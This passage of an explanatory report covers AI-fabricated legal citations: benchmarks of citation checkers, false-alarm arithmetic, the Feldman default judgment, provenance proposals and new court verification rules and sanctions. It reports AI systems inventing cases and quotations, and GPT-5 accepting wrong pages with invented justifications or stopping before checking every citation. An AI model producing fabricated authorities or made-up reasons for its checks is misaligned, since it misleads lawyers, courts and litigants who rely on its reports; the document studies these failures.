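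A lookup can also fail when the citation is real. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs and could not find about 10% of them in CourtListener, the free database. Most of these citations referred to real decisions by a number that Westlaw or Lexis had assigned.

### Legal warrant

A real case on the right topic may still be the wrong authority for a claim. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that tests of legal AI should check whether each important claim has "legal warrant", meaning that the cited source justifies the claim in a particular legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. The source has to exist, support the claim, apply in that context, be current, and have the legal force that the answer gives it.

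A lawyer who accurately quoted Judge Neals's first CorMedix opinion on 22 July 2025 was quoting a ruling in force, but by the next day the opinion had been withdrawn. The case name, reference and wording would have matched on both days, so the date matters. A decision's legal force matters too. In *Mata*, Avianca could properly cite the real *Ireland* decision as persuasive, but not as binding on another trial court.

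Liu and colleagues' five error types do not cover date, jurisdiction or legal force, and CourtListener does not record whether a precedent is still good law. A checker could therefore get a perfect score on their test and still accept a citation to a case that a higher court has overruled.

Taranukhin and Shwartz also replace the usual yes-or-no question of whether a source supports a claim with seven labels. The source may support the claim directly, through a legal inference, or only in part. It may contradict the claim, not address it, or not apply at all. The seventh label is for unsettled law. Partial support is easy to miss. For example, a source may give the 30-day limit for ordinary civil appeals, but a different limit applies if the person asking has sued a federal agency.

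The evidence for this approach is still thin. In a pilot, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote 18 sample answers to six questions by hand and labeled 42 pairs of claims and sources. They gave the faulty answers real, relevant citations, so the pilot shows that people can apply the labels, but not how often real systems make such errors. They concede that their case would be weaker if the labels rarely changed the verdict on a system. They estimate that a first proper test with 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time. That is modest for a public benchmark, but the method is far too slow for routinely checking every brief.

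### A test with 1,107 faulty citations

Liu and colleagues built a test of how well AI systems find citation errors. It has 1,300 short texts with 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them faulty. A thousand of the texts are excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in half of the excerpts. The other 300 texts are descriptions of court holdings that language models wrote for an earlier study. Only 42 of those 300 were right when checked against Westlaw.

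Liu and colleagues tested each system on 390 of the texts. In their main setup, a model could take up to 30 steps per text to search CourtListener and the web, open opinions and search inside them. It kept a list of which citations were correct, faulty or still undecided. GPT-5 used an average of 15.3 steps and found 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% without searching. The researchers also tried a newer commercial system, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which found fewer errors but raised far fewer false alarms.

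| Type of error | Number in all 1,300 texts | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 158 | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name mismatch | 189 | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 177 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 167 | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated content | 416 | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All types | 1,107 | 84.4% | 62.8% |

The perfect score on non-existent cases is less impressive than it looks, because the test citations used random numbers and named series of law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". The researchers did this to be sure that the citations were false, but invented citations in practice usually name a real series. The name mismatches are a better guide, because an invented citation with plausible numbers often points to a real case with a different name, as *Varghese* did. GPT-5 found all of those mismatches too.

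GPT-5 had several avoidable problems. It reached the 30-step limit on almost 30% of the texts, which accounts for 37% of the errors it missed. Another 31% of the misses came from unreliable behavior, such as stopping before it had checked every citation. GPT-5 also repeated a lookup in about 40% of the texts. These problems are likely to get worse with full briefs, because the median text in the test has two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000.

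### F1 and false alarms

Recall is the share of the errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right. F1 combines them into one score that is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-5's precision was 40.8% and its recall was 84.4%, so its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, was 55.0%. Claude Code had lower recall but a precision of 76.1%, which raised its F1 to 68.8%. Liu and colleagues counted an alarm as correct if the flagged words contained the planted error or were part of it. This is generous, because a system that flagged a whole paragraph would get credit for an error anywhere in it.

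Both precision and F1 depend on how common errors are, and about a quarter of the citations in this test are faulty. Most briefs should have far fewer errors. Estimating how a checker would perform on such a brief requires the number of false alarms per correct citation, which the published scores do not give directly. The recall figures are consistent with 314 errors in the 390 test texts, of which GPT-5 found 265. At 40.8% precision, it must have raised about 650 alarms, some 385 of them false. If the test texts contain a proportional share of all the citations, about 1,036 of the citations in them were correct. GPT-5 therefore raised about 37 false alarms per 100 correct citations. The same calculation gives about 6 for Claude Code.

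The next table applies these rates to 1,000 citations. Its middle row uses 6.57%, the share of citations that GPT-5.1 invented in the drafting experiment.

| Share of citations that are faulty | GPT-5: errors found | GPT-5: false alarms | Claude Code: errors found | Claude Code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23%, as in the test | 196 | 285 | 146 | 46 |
| 6.57% | 55 | 347 | 41 | 56 |
| 1% | 8 | 368 | 6 | 59 |

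If 1% of citations were faulty, about 2% of GPT-5's alarms and about 10% of Claude Code's would be right. A law clerk who investigated 40 false alarms for each real error would probably soon stop reading them carefully. The tools look more useful if 6.57% of citations are faulty. A person who followed up only Claude Code's alarms would then check about 97 of every 1,000 citations, but would miss more than a third of the errors.

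These estimates assume that the mix of errors and the rate of false alarms stay the same, which they may not. Some alarms counted as false may also be correct. GPT-5 found more than ten real mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and the researchers corrected their answer key. But they reviewed only the alarms about non-existent cases, names and quotations, so the key may still mark some mistakes about pages and holdings as correct.

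Gaps in CourtListener explain only a small part of GPT-5's false alarms. The test texts contain 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup does not find. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them, and those flags make up roughly a tenth of its false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged two-thirds of them, apparently because it treated a missing record as proof that the citation was invented.

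### Models that accept the right topic on the wrong page

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on wrong pages largely to missing page numbers, since a fifth of the opinions that the models retrieved lacked usable text or page numbers. This can't be the whole explanation, because models also miss wrong pages when they don't have to look anything up. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page, and they caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. When Verma replaced the citation with one from an unrelated document, they caught 93% to 100% of the replacements.

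In one example, a passage quotes an appeals court on the need to read statements in context and cites page 364 of a decision about a Trump casino. Verma changed the page to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified it with a sentence that does not appear on the page. About two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong acceptances came with such invented reasons, which could easily convince a lawyer who read only the explanation.

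The models seem to accept these citations because the page concerns the right dispute or doctrine. If so, they would also accept a real case cited for a holding it does not contain, which is a more harmful error. A checker should run a plain text search before using a language model, because the search would catch some of these mistakes. Most of Verma's altered citations came with a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words were nowhere on the page.

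Verma also tried stricter instructions, which told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on topic. In court opinions, the models then caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages, but every model also flagged more of the valid citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 36% of the valid citations, up from 12%. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 5% with the stricter instructions, but it still missed almost half of the wrong pages. Legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with Verma's answer key 84% to 88% of the time, so a few of the "misses" may be pages that do support the point.

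Models are also more likely to wrongly accept a claim that an opinion does not address than one it contradicts. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of recent decisions by New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them. The models wrongly accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it did not address. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, but Demir and Canbaz had also used it to prepare material for the test, which may have raised its score.

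Demir and Canbaz apply a stricter standard of support than a lawyer would. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision identifies that offense only by the number of the traffic law that the defendant broke. Demir and Canbaz count the claim as unsupported because the decision never uses those words. Under Taranukhin and Shwartz's labels, it would be supported by inference. Models that accepted the claim were wrong only if a checker must ignore what the statute says.

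### Asking two models

The seven models in that test often made different errors. For 290 of the claims, at least three models were wrong, but all seven were wrong on only eight. This suggests that a second model could catch many of the first one's mistakes.

Demir tested the idea in the study of missing holdings, in which text-generating models chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the items where none was right. The study also included four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The most cautious, TypeSafe's Jev, chose a holding in 30% of those items. But it also answered "none of these" for 26% of the items that had a right holding, compared with 4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Users can make a decision model more or less cautious by changing the probability at which it answers "none". When Demir compared the decision models at Gemini's 4% rate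 of wrong "none" answers, all four recognized fewer missing holdings than Gemini did.

Decision models are still useful as a second opinion because they cost so little. Under Demir's agreement rule, a system accepts Gemini's answer only if a decision model, Perplexity's pplx-decider, picks the same option. Everything else goes to a person. The results, as shares of all items, were:

| | Gemini alone | Gemini with the agreement rule |
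|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Needless reviews | 3.0% | 12.7% |

A needless review is an item that goes to a person although the right holding was on the list. The rule therefore prevents 9.0 wrong citations per 100 items at the price of 9.7 more needless reviews. If a wrong citation costs k times as much as a needless review, the two approaches cost the same when:

18.4k + 3.0 = 9.4k + 12.7, so k = 9.7 ÷ 9.0 ≈ 1.1

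The rule is worth using whenever a wrong citation does more than about 1.1 times the harm of a needless review. Most lawyers should use it, because a needless review takes a few minutes with a database and a wrong citation can lead to a sanction. Demir calculates that if a wrong citation is ten times as bad as a needless review, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the items to a person and lets wrong citations through in about 2% of items or fewer.

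People would have to check more than 12.7% of the items, because that figure leaves out those that had no right holding and were correctly sent to a person. About 31% of the items had no right holding. Even if all the remaining wrong citations came from that group, another 22% of the items would need a person's attention, for a total of at least a third. The share should be lower in everyday use if the right authority is missing less often than in this test.

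The two models also make many of the same mistakes. Since the rule only halves the wrong citations, pplx-decider must have picked the same wrong holding in about half the cases where Gemini was wrong. In one item that Demir reproduces, all six text-generating models chose the same wrong holding. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two readers whose mistakes are independent.

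### Feldman's three rounds of AI review

Feldman told Failla that he had put a brief through three rounds of AI review before filing it. He represented Affable Avenue, a defendant in a suit by Flycatcher Toys and a related company over trademarks and allegedly stolen goods. His brief of 20 June 2025, which asked the court to dismiss the suit, cited 60 cases, and by his own count 14 of them did not exist.

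Under oath, Feldman said he had found cases through Google and run some of his arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features. He then checked the brief's citations with Paxton AI and finally put the brief "through AI to check again". He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. He suggested that the automated review had introduced the errors and that he had mistaken them for corrections.

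Failla accepted that AI had invented the cases, but she did not believe much of Feldman's account of how he checked them, which she found incoherent. He may not have used vLex or Paxton AI as he described, so the ruling is poor evidence of how well they detect invented cases.

The number of invented cases also makes it unlikely that Feldman ran three effective checks. If each round had independently caught just half of them, one in eight would have survived all three. For 14 to survive, the brief would have needed about 112 invented cases at the start, but it cited only 60 cases in total. If Feldman did run the three rounds, the tools must have missed the same cases, added new ones, or never looked the citations up in a reliable database, unless they flagged problems and he did not act on them.

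The errors continued after the judge demanded an explanation. Feldman's response quoted a law firm's online article about the *Mata* ruling but attributed the words to the ruling itself. He said he had used another AI tool, NotebookLM, to review that response. The invented *Himmelstein* citation followed in August, although Feldman had cited the real case of that name correctly earlier in the suit.

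On 5 February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on its defense. The court will set the damages later. She ruled this way because Feldman had knowingly used unreliable methods, had refused to verify his filings and had not been honest about it. She did not object to the use of AI in itself. Even if his whole account were true, he would have broken the rules by citing cases he had not read. Affable's remedy is presumably to sue its lawyer for malpractice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026).

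Feldman could have used Westlaw and Lexis at a bar association library, but he said he had not had time to go. Two days after Feldman filed the brief, Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant seeking dismissal, sent him a list of the faulty citations. Feldman asked MacMull to "run" the corrected version too, which Failla understood as a request to check its citations, and MacMull refused.

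## Official sources, duties to verify and sanctions

A citation checker can compare a citation only with the records it can access, so its results depend on how courts, legislatures and companies publish their rules. Provenance is a record that lets a reader trace a rule to the body that made it and to the text that body published. It has four parts, which expose different errors.

| Part | What it exposes | What still gets through |
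|---|---|---|
| A complete public register of the body's rules | A rule that nobody made, such as the "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act" | A real rule that does not apply |
| A stable identifier, which the body assigns itself | A name attached to another case's number, as with *Varghese* | A correct name and number next to a false quotation |
| A version date | A repealed or withdrawn text, such as the first CorMedix opinion | A current rule that someone misdescribes |
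| A signed official text | A forged or altered copy, such as the opinions ChatGPT generated for Schwartz | A genuine text that contains mistakes, or that someone misdescribes |

### Registers and identifiers

How much a missing entry proves depends on how complete the register is. Suppose 5 of every 100 citations in a set of briefs do not exist, and a free collection holds 90% of the real decisions. That is about the share of brief citations that Liu and colleagues could find in CourtListener. A search will then fail for all 5 invented citations and for 9.5 of the 95 real ones. The chance that a citation is invented when the search does not find it is:

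5 ÷ (5 + 9.5) ≈ 34%

So the citation is still more likely to be real. If the collection held 99.9% of real decisions, the figure would be 98%. Registers of statutes come much closer to that level of coverage than collections of court decisions. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this from the Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener. These tools can't confirm a decision that the collection lacks.

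Identifiers cause some of the gaps, because a person without a subscription may be unable to look up a Westlaw or Lexis number. Many courts outside the United States issue their own neutral citations. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, for example, is 2024 BCCRT 149, which gives the year, the tribunal and a serial number. Any website can index the decision under that citation, and the tribunal can share it without a publisher's permission.

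A model can still invent a neutral citation. If a court numbered 500 decisions in a year, a citation to number 900 is obviously false, but a citation to number 300 leads to a real case. The reader has to open that case and check that its name matches the one cited.

### Dates and signatures

A version date matters because a rule can be real but out of date. The official website for British legislation lets readers see many acts as they stood on an earlier date. If courts kept withdrawn opinions public, they could add the dates each was in force.

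A digital signature shows that a text is the one the publisher released. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a code from the document, and anyone can test the code with a matching public key. Changing a single character makes the test fail. The US Government Publishing Office signs the electronic copies of federal laws this way. About 20 American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act, a 2011 model law that requires a state to give readers a way to authenticate the legal texts it publishes online as official.

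Signatures would have exposed the opinions that LoDuca filed in *Mata*, since no court could have signed them. But this works only where readers expect a signature and treat its absence as suspicious. A signature also establishes only who issued a text, not its quality. Judge Wingate did issue his first order in Mississippi, so a signature on it would have been valid even though the order contained false quotations.

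### A real source cited for something it does not say

The invented quotations from *Manzano*, *Durden* and *Lang* in the *Payne* order would pass all four checks, because the cases exist and a perfect archive would have supplied a dated, signed copy of each. Only comparing the quotations with the text of the cases would reveal that they were invented.

Courts can make the comparison easier by requiring each party to link or attach its authorities with the relevant passage marked. The Court of Appeal in London already requires a bundle of authorities marked this way for its hearings. Leslie could not have marked a sentence that *Manzano* does not contain. A false paraphrase is harder to stop, because a lawyer can mark a passage that is on the right topic but does not support the claim, and the reader has to notice. Even then, the reader has to judge only one paragraph instead of searching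 a whole opinion, though the paragraph may mislead without its context.

Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* proposes building citation checks into India's electronic filing system. When a lawyer uploads a document, software would look up each cited case and search the judgment for the quoted paragraph. If a check failed, the filing would still go through, but the judge would see a flag before the hearing. The proposal responds to judges' severe shortage of time. It cites a study of more than 1,700 Indian district courts, where the median workload was 4,270 cases per judge per year, and estimates that a judge has 14 to 17 minutes for each case on a hearing day.

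All six citations in the Essel insolvency case would have failed this check. But the tribunal had apparently found those precedents itself, and the proposed software would examine only what lawyers file. To catch such errors, courts would have to run it on their own draft orders too. It would also miss a false summary of a real holding if the summary contained no quotation.

### Bots that may only quote published policy

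A company or agency can use the same method for its chatbot. Staff keep a set of policy pages, each with an owner and a date. When a customer asks a question, the model may choose a passage, but ordinary software copies the words from the page, so the model cannot rewrite them. The customer sees the passage, its date and a link. If no passage fits well enough, the bot sends the question to a person. The company keeps a copy of every exchange.

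Under this design, Air Canada's bot would have shown Moffatt the sentence that ruled out requests after travel. Cursor had no page about a one-device limit, so its bot would have had nothing to quote and would have passed the question on. Cursor could also have stated on its terms page that no other restrictions apply. Users could then have treated the rule's absence from that page as proof that it did not exist.

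The bot can still pick the wrong passage, leave out the next paragraph, which may contain the exception, or quote an outdated page. A stricter matching threshold makes wrong passages less likely but sends more questions to staff. This would have been manageable for New York City's chatbot. At the volume the Comptroller counted in mid-2025, handing over one question in five would have given staff about seven a day.

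An English regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, applied a similar limit to a law firm when it authorized Garfield.Law in May 2025. The firm uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims process. Its system may not propose case law, because the regulator saw a high risk that it would invent cases. Clients approve each step, and named solicitors remain responsible for the work. The limit has little effect on the firm's work, since most claims over an unpaid invoice depend on the contract and not on precedent. A firm that handles appeals could hardly work this way. The ban also does not cover invented deadlines or misdescribed court procedures, so the solicitors still have to check for those.

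### Duties to verify

Since 15 June 2026, everyone who signs a court filing in Florida has promised that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) contains the amended rule and forbids the state's lower courts to impose their own requirements for AI disclosure or certification. Several had done so, and the justices wanted one rule for the whole state. Florida's promise seems more useful than the disclosure that judges in Cherokee County, Georgia, now require, because it covers false citations whether or not AI produced them.

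Under the Florida rule, a signer promises only "to the best of the signer's knowledge" that a document has good grounds, but the promise about authorities has no such qualification. Even an honest mistake therefore breaks it, although judges may choose not to punish one. Sanctions can range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case and apply equally to people without lawyers.

It is less clear whether "accurately cited" covers a real case with a misstated holding. The proposal in the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) covers holdings explicitly by having signers confirm that "citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". A comment explains that the rule is not meant for disputes over how to interpret real authorities, though lawyers will sometimes disagree about when an aggressive reading becomes a fabricated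 holding. Texas would also require proportionate sanctions. A judge would have to try a milder sanction, or explain why one would not be enough, before striking a filing, dismissing a case or holding someone in contempt.

The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes furthest on content. Lawyers would have to ensure that no authority they cite to a court is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context", and to verify authorities they cite to clients and opponents. Managers would have to make reasonable efforts to set up internal policies on AI, a duty that resembles the Georgia majority's view that the district attorney's office should answer for Leslie's unchecked work. Indisputably's *California’s Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations* points out that the proposal only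 spells out duties lawyers already have. The proposal would add these details in comments to the rules, which guide California lawyers but are not a basis for discipline.

None of these rules applies to a judge who puts an invented case into a ruling. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) separately required any California court that did not ban generative AI to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. The policy must require reasonable steps to verify AI material. It covers court staff in all their work, but covers judges only outside their "adjudicative role" of deciding cases. For that role, a parallel standard sets out what judges "should" do, including checking material that others prepare for them.

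A California law clerk who drafted an order as Wingate's clerk did would therefore be required to check it, but the judge who signed it would only be advised to. The rule requires disclosure only when a public document "consists entirely" of AI output, so a document with one sentence written by a person needs no disclosure.

India's courts have also focused on their own staff. According to Law and Other Things, judges and staff are supposed to verify AI summaries and precedents under a Supreme Court white paper of November 2025, but the paper has no means of enforcement. The Kerala High Court's policy for lower courts is binding and bans the use of AI to reach findings or judgments. A judge who skips verification can face disciplinary proceedings. The Andhra Pradesh judge in *Gummadi* would have broken this policy if she had worked in Kerala.

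The newest rule in the United States, from the federal appeals court in Denver, will require lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human verified every cited authority and quotation, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). In June 2026, Connecticut's state judges adopted a requirement to independently verify AI-generated citations and evidence, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

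The table shows the position as of early December 2026. The Texas entry relies on the Supreme Court of Texas' *Rules Advisories*, a list of its orders, and the State Bar of California entry relies on the bar's *Public Comment* page.

| Rule | Who has to verify | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Florida rule 2.515 | Everyone who signs a filing | In force since 15 June 2026 |
| California rule 10.430 | Court staff, and judges when not deciding cases | In force since 1 September 2025 |
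| California standard 10.80 | Judges when deciding cases | In effect since 1 September 2025, but only advice |
| Tenth Circuit rule | Lawyers and people without lawyers | Begins at the start of 2027 |
| Texas rule 13 | Everyone who signs a filing | Proposed for 1 October 2026; no final approval on the court's list by 4 September |
| State Bar of California's comments | Lawyers | Proposed; open for comment until 12 January 2027 |

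### The range of penalties

Penalties for similar conduct vary widely. Buckley (2026) reports in *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* that the court fined one party $500 in June 2026 and allowed a corrected filing. A lawyer in an Oregon district court had to pay $110,000, which Buckley describes as the highest penalty so far. Two lawyers for the chief executive of the bedding company MyPillow paid $3,000 each over filings with dozens of mistakes.

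Some judges order lawyers to pay the people who checked their citations. A New York federal judge who had already ended a case over false citations ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The description fits Feldman, whose client lost by default. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay the Law Society of Ontario C$31,150 in costs, which an expert in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called the highest figure in the country.

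Other penalties affect a lawyer's right to work. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a California lawyer can no longer represent the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance case and must pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. A Florida appeals court fined a lawyer over at least 46 fabrications and referred the lawyer to the state bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

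A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The decision rewards honesty, but it also gives other local lawyers reason to think they may escape a fine for filing a brief that a colleague sends too late for them to read. That habit helped the invented cases in *Mata* reach the judge.

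### Whether sanctions deter

Courts have raised penalties because milder ones seemed not to work. Liu and colleagues quote a judge's conclusion that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". The growth of Charlotin's database, which more than doubled between November 2025 and October 2026, appears to support this. But a count of recorded cases combines three quantities:

recorded cases = AI-drafted filings × share with an invention × share that courts catch and report

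The following figures are invented for illustration.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted filings | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Share with an invention | 2% | 1% |
| Share that courts catch and report | 20% | 25% |
| Recorded cases | 400 | 1,000 |

Lawyers in this example became twice as careful, yet the recorded cases rose by 150%. Nobody knows the real number of AI-drafted filings, but it has probably grown a lot. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Liu and colleagues also expect cheaper drafting to increase the total number of filings, which would mean more checking even if models invented less.

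A fall in the number of cases would be just as hard to interpret. Henderson reports that Charlotin has found a decrease in 2026 and attributes it to greater awareness and better models. The yearly total cannot have fallen, since more than half of the matters in Charlotin's database by October were from that year. He may mean that the monthly number has dropped from a peak. But better models could explain that drop even if sanctions had no effect.

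The Tenth Circuit's new rule offers a chance for a better test. Researchers could look up every citation in random samples of briefs from before and after 1 January 2027, and do the same in an appeals court without such a rule. If 2% of briefs contained an invented case before the rule, an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1% would require this many briefs in each sample:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300

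Comparing the change in two courts would take more work. Software could do most of the lookups, and people could examine the citations it failed to find.

A rough calculation shows how a penalty might change a lawyer's choice. Suppose checking ten citations takes an hour, which is worth $300. At GPT-5.1's error rate, a ten-citation brief has about a 49% chance of containing an invented case. If courts catch one such brief in ten and fine the lawyer $5,000, skipping the check costs an average of:

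0.49 × 0.10 × $5,000 = $245

Skipping verification would then save money. Courts could reverse this by raising the fine to about $6,100 or by catching one faulty brief in eight. The estimate excludes damage to the lawyer's reputation and harm to the client, which matter more to many lawyers than the fine. Criminologists have generally found that the chance of being caught deters people more than the size of the penalty does, which is a reason to prefer better detection to heavier fines.

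Neither will deter people who don't realize they are taking a risk. In the other Oregon case, the plaintiffs used a tool called LegalAI to prepare a petition with nonexistent cases and false quotations. The justices told them to correct it. Less than 12 hours later, the plaintiffs filed a declaration citing at least four more nonexistent cases, and the court dismissed the petition. They had every reason to be careful by then, so they probably did not know how to check a citation.

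### Who bears heavier penalties

The argument for heavier penalties starts with the burden that invented citations place on others. Ankur Doshi, the Oregon State Bar's general counsel, told OPB that they make work for the court and raise the other side's fees. Chief Justice Meagan Flynn said the time courts spend on them comes "at the expense of other cases". A small fine leaves the opponent to pay most of the added fees. Exempting people without lawyers from penalties would not solve this, because their opponents may not have lawyers either, as in the Connecticut case *Cojom v. Roblen*.

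But most of the recorded American cases involve people without lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher whom Willison quotes, says they use free or cheap AI tools because of the cost of legal representation, and calls it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed by" these tools. Liu and colleagues add that these people often don't know that AI can invent a case. Under Florida's rule, they make the same promise as a law firm with a Westlaw subscription. They can't easily keep that promise if a decision exists only in a commercial database.

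The same penalty also does them more harm. A firm can pay $3,000 and carry on, but a tenant fighting an eviction may have to give up. Ending a case can punish someone for another person's mistake, as the default judgment against Affable Avenue did.

It makes sense for the penalty to depend on what the person could have done. A lawyer who files invented cases should normally pay the other side's costs of exposing them. A person without a lawyer should first get a list of the citations that failed verification, a link to a free collection of legal sources and a chance to correct the filing. Those who ignore that chance should be penalized. The Texas proposal would push judges in this direction by requiring them to consider milder sanctions first.

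An automatic citation lookup at filing would help people without lawyers more than any change in penalties, because the warning would arrive before the opponent had spent anything. The lookup should not reject documents, because in a collection with CourtListener's gaps, about one real citation in ten would fail, and the people least able to supply a copy from Westlaw would be the first to lose their filings.
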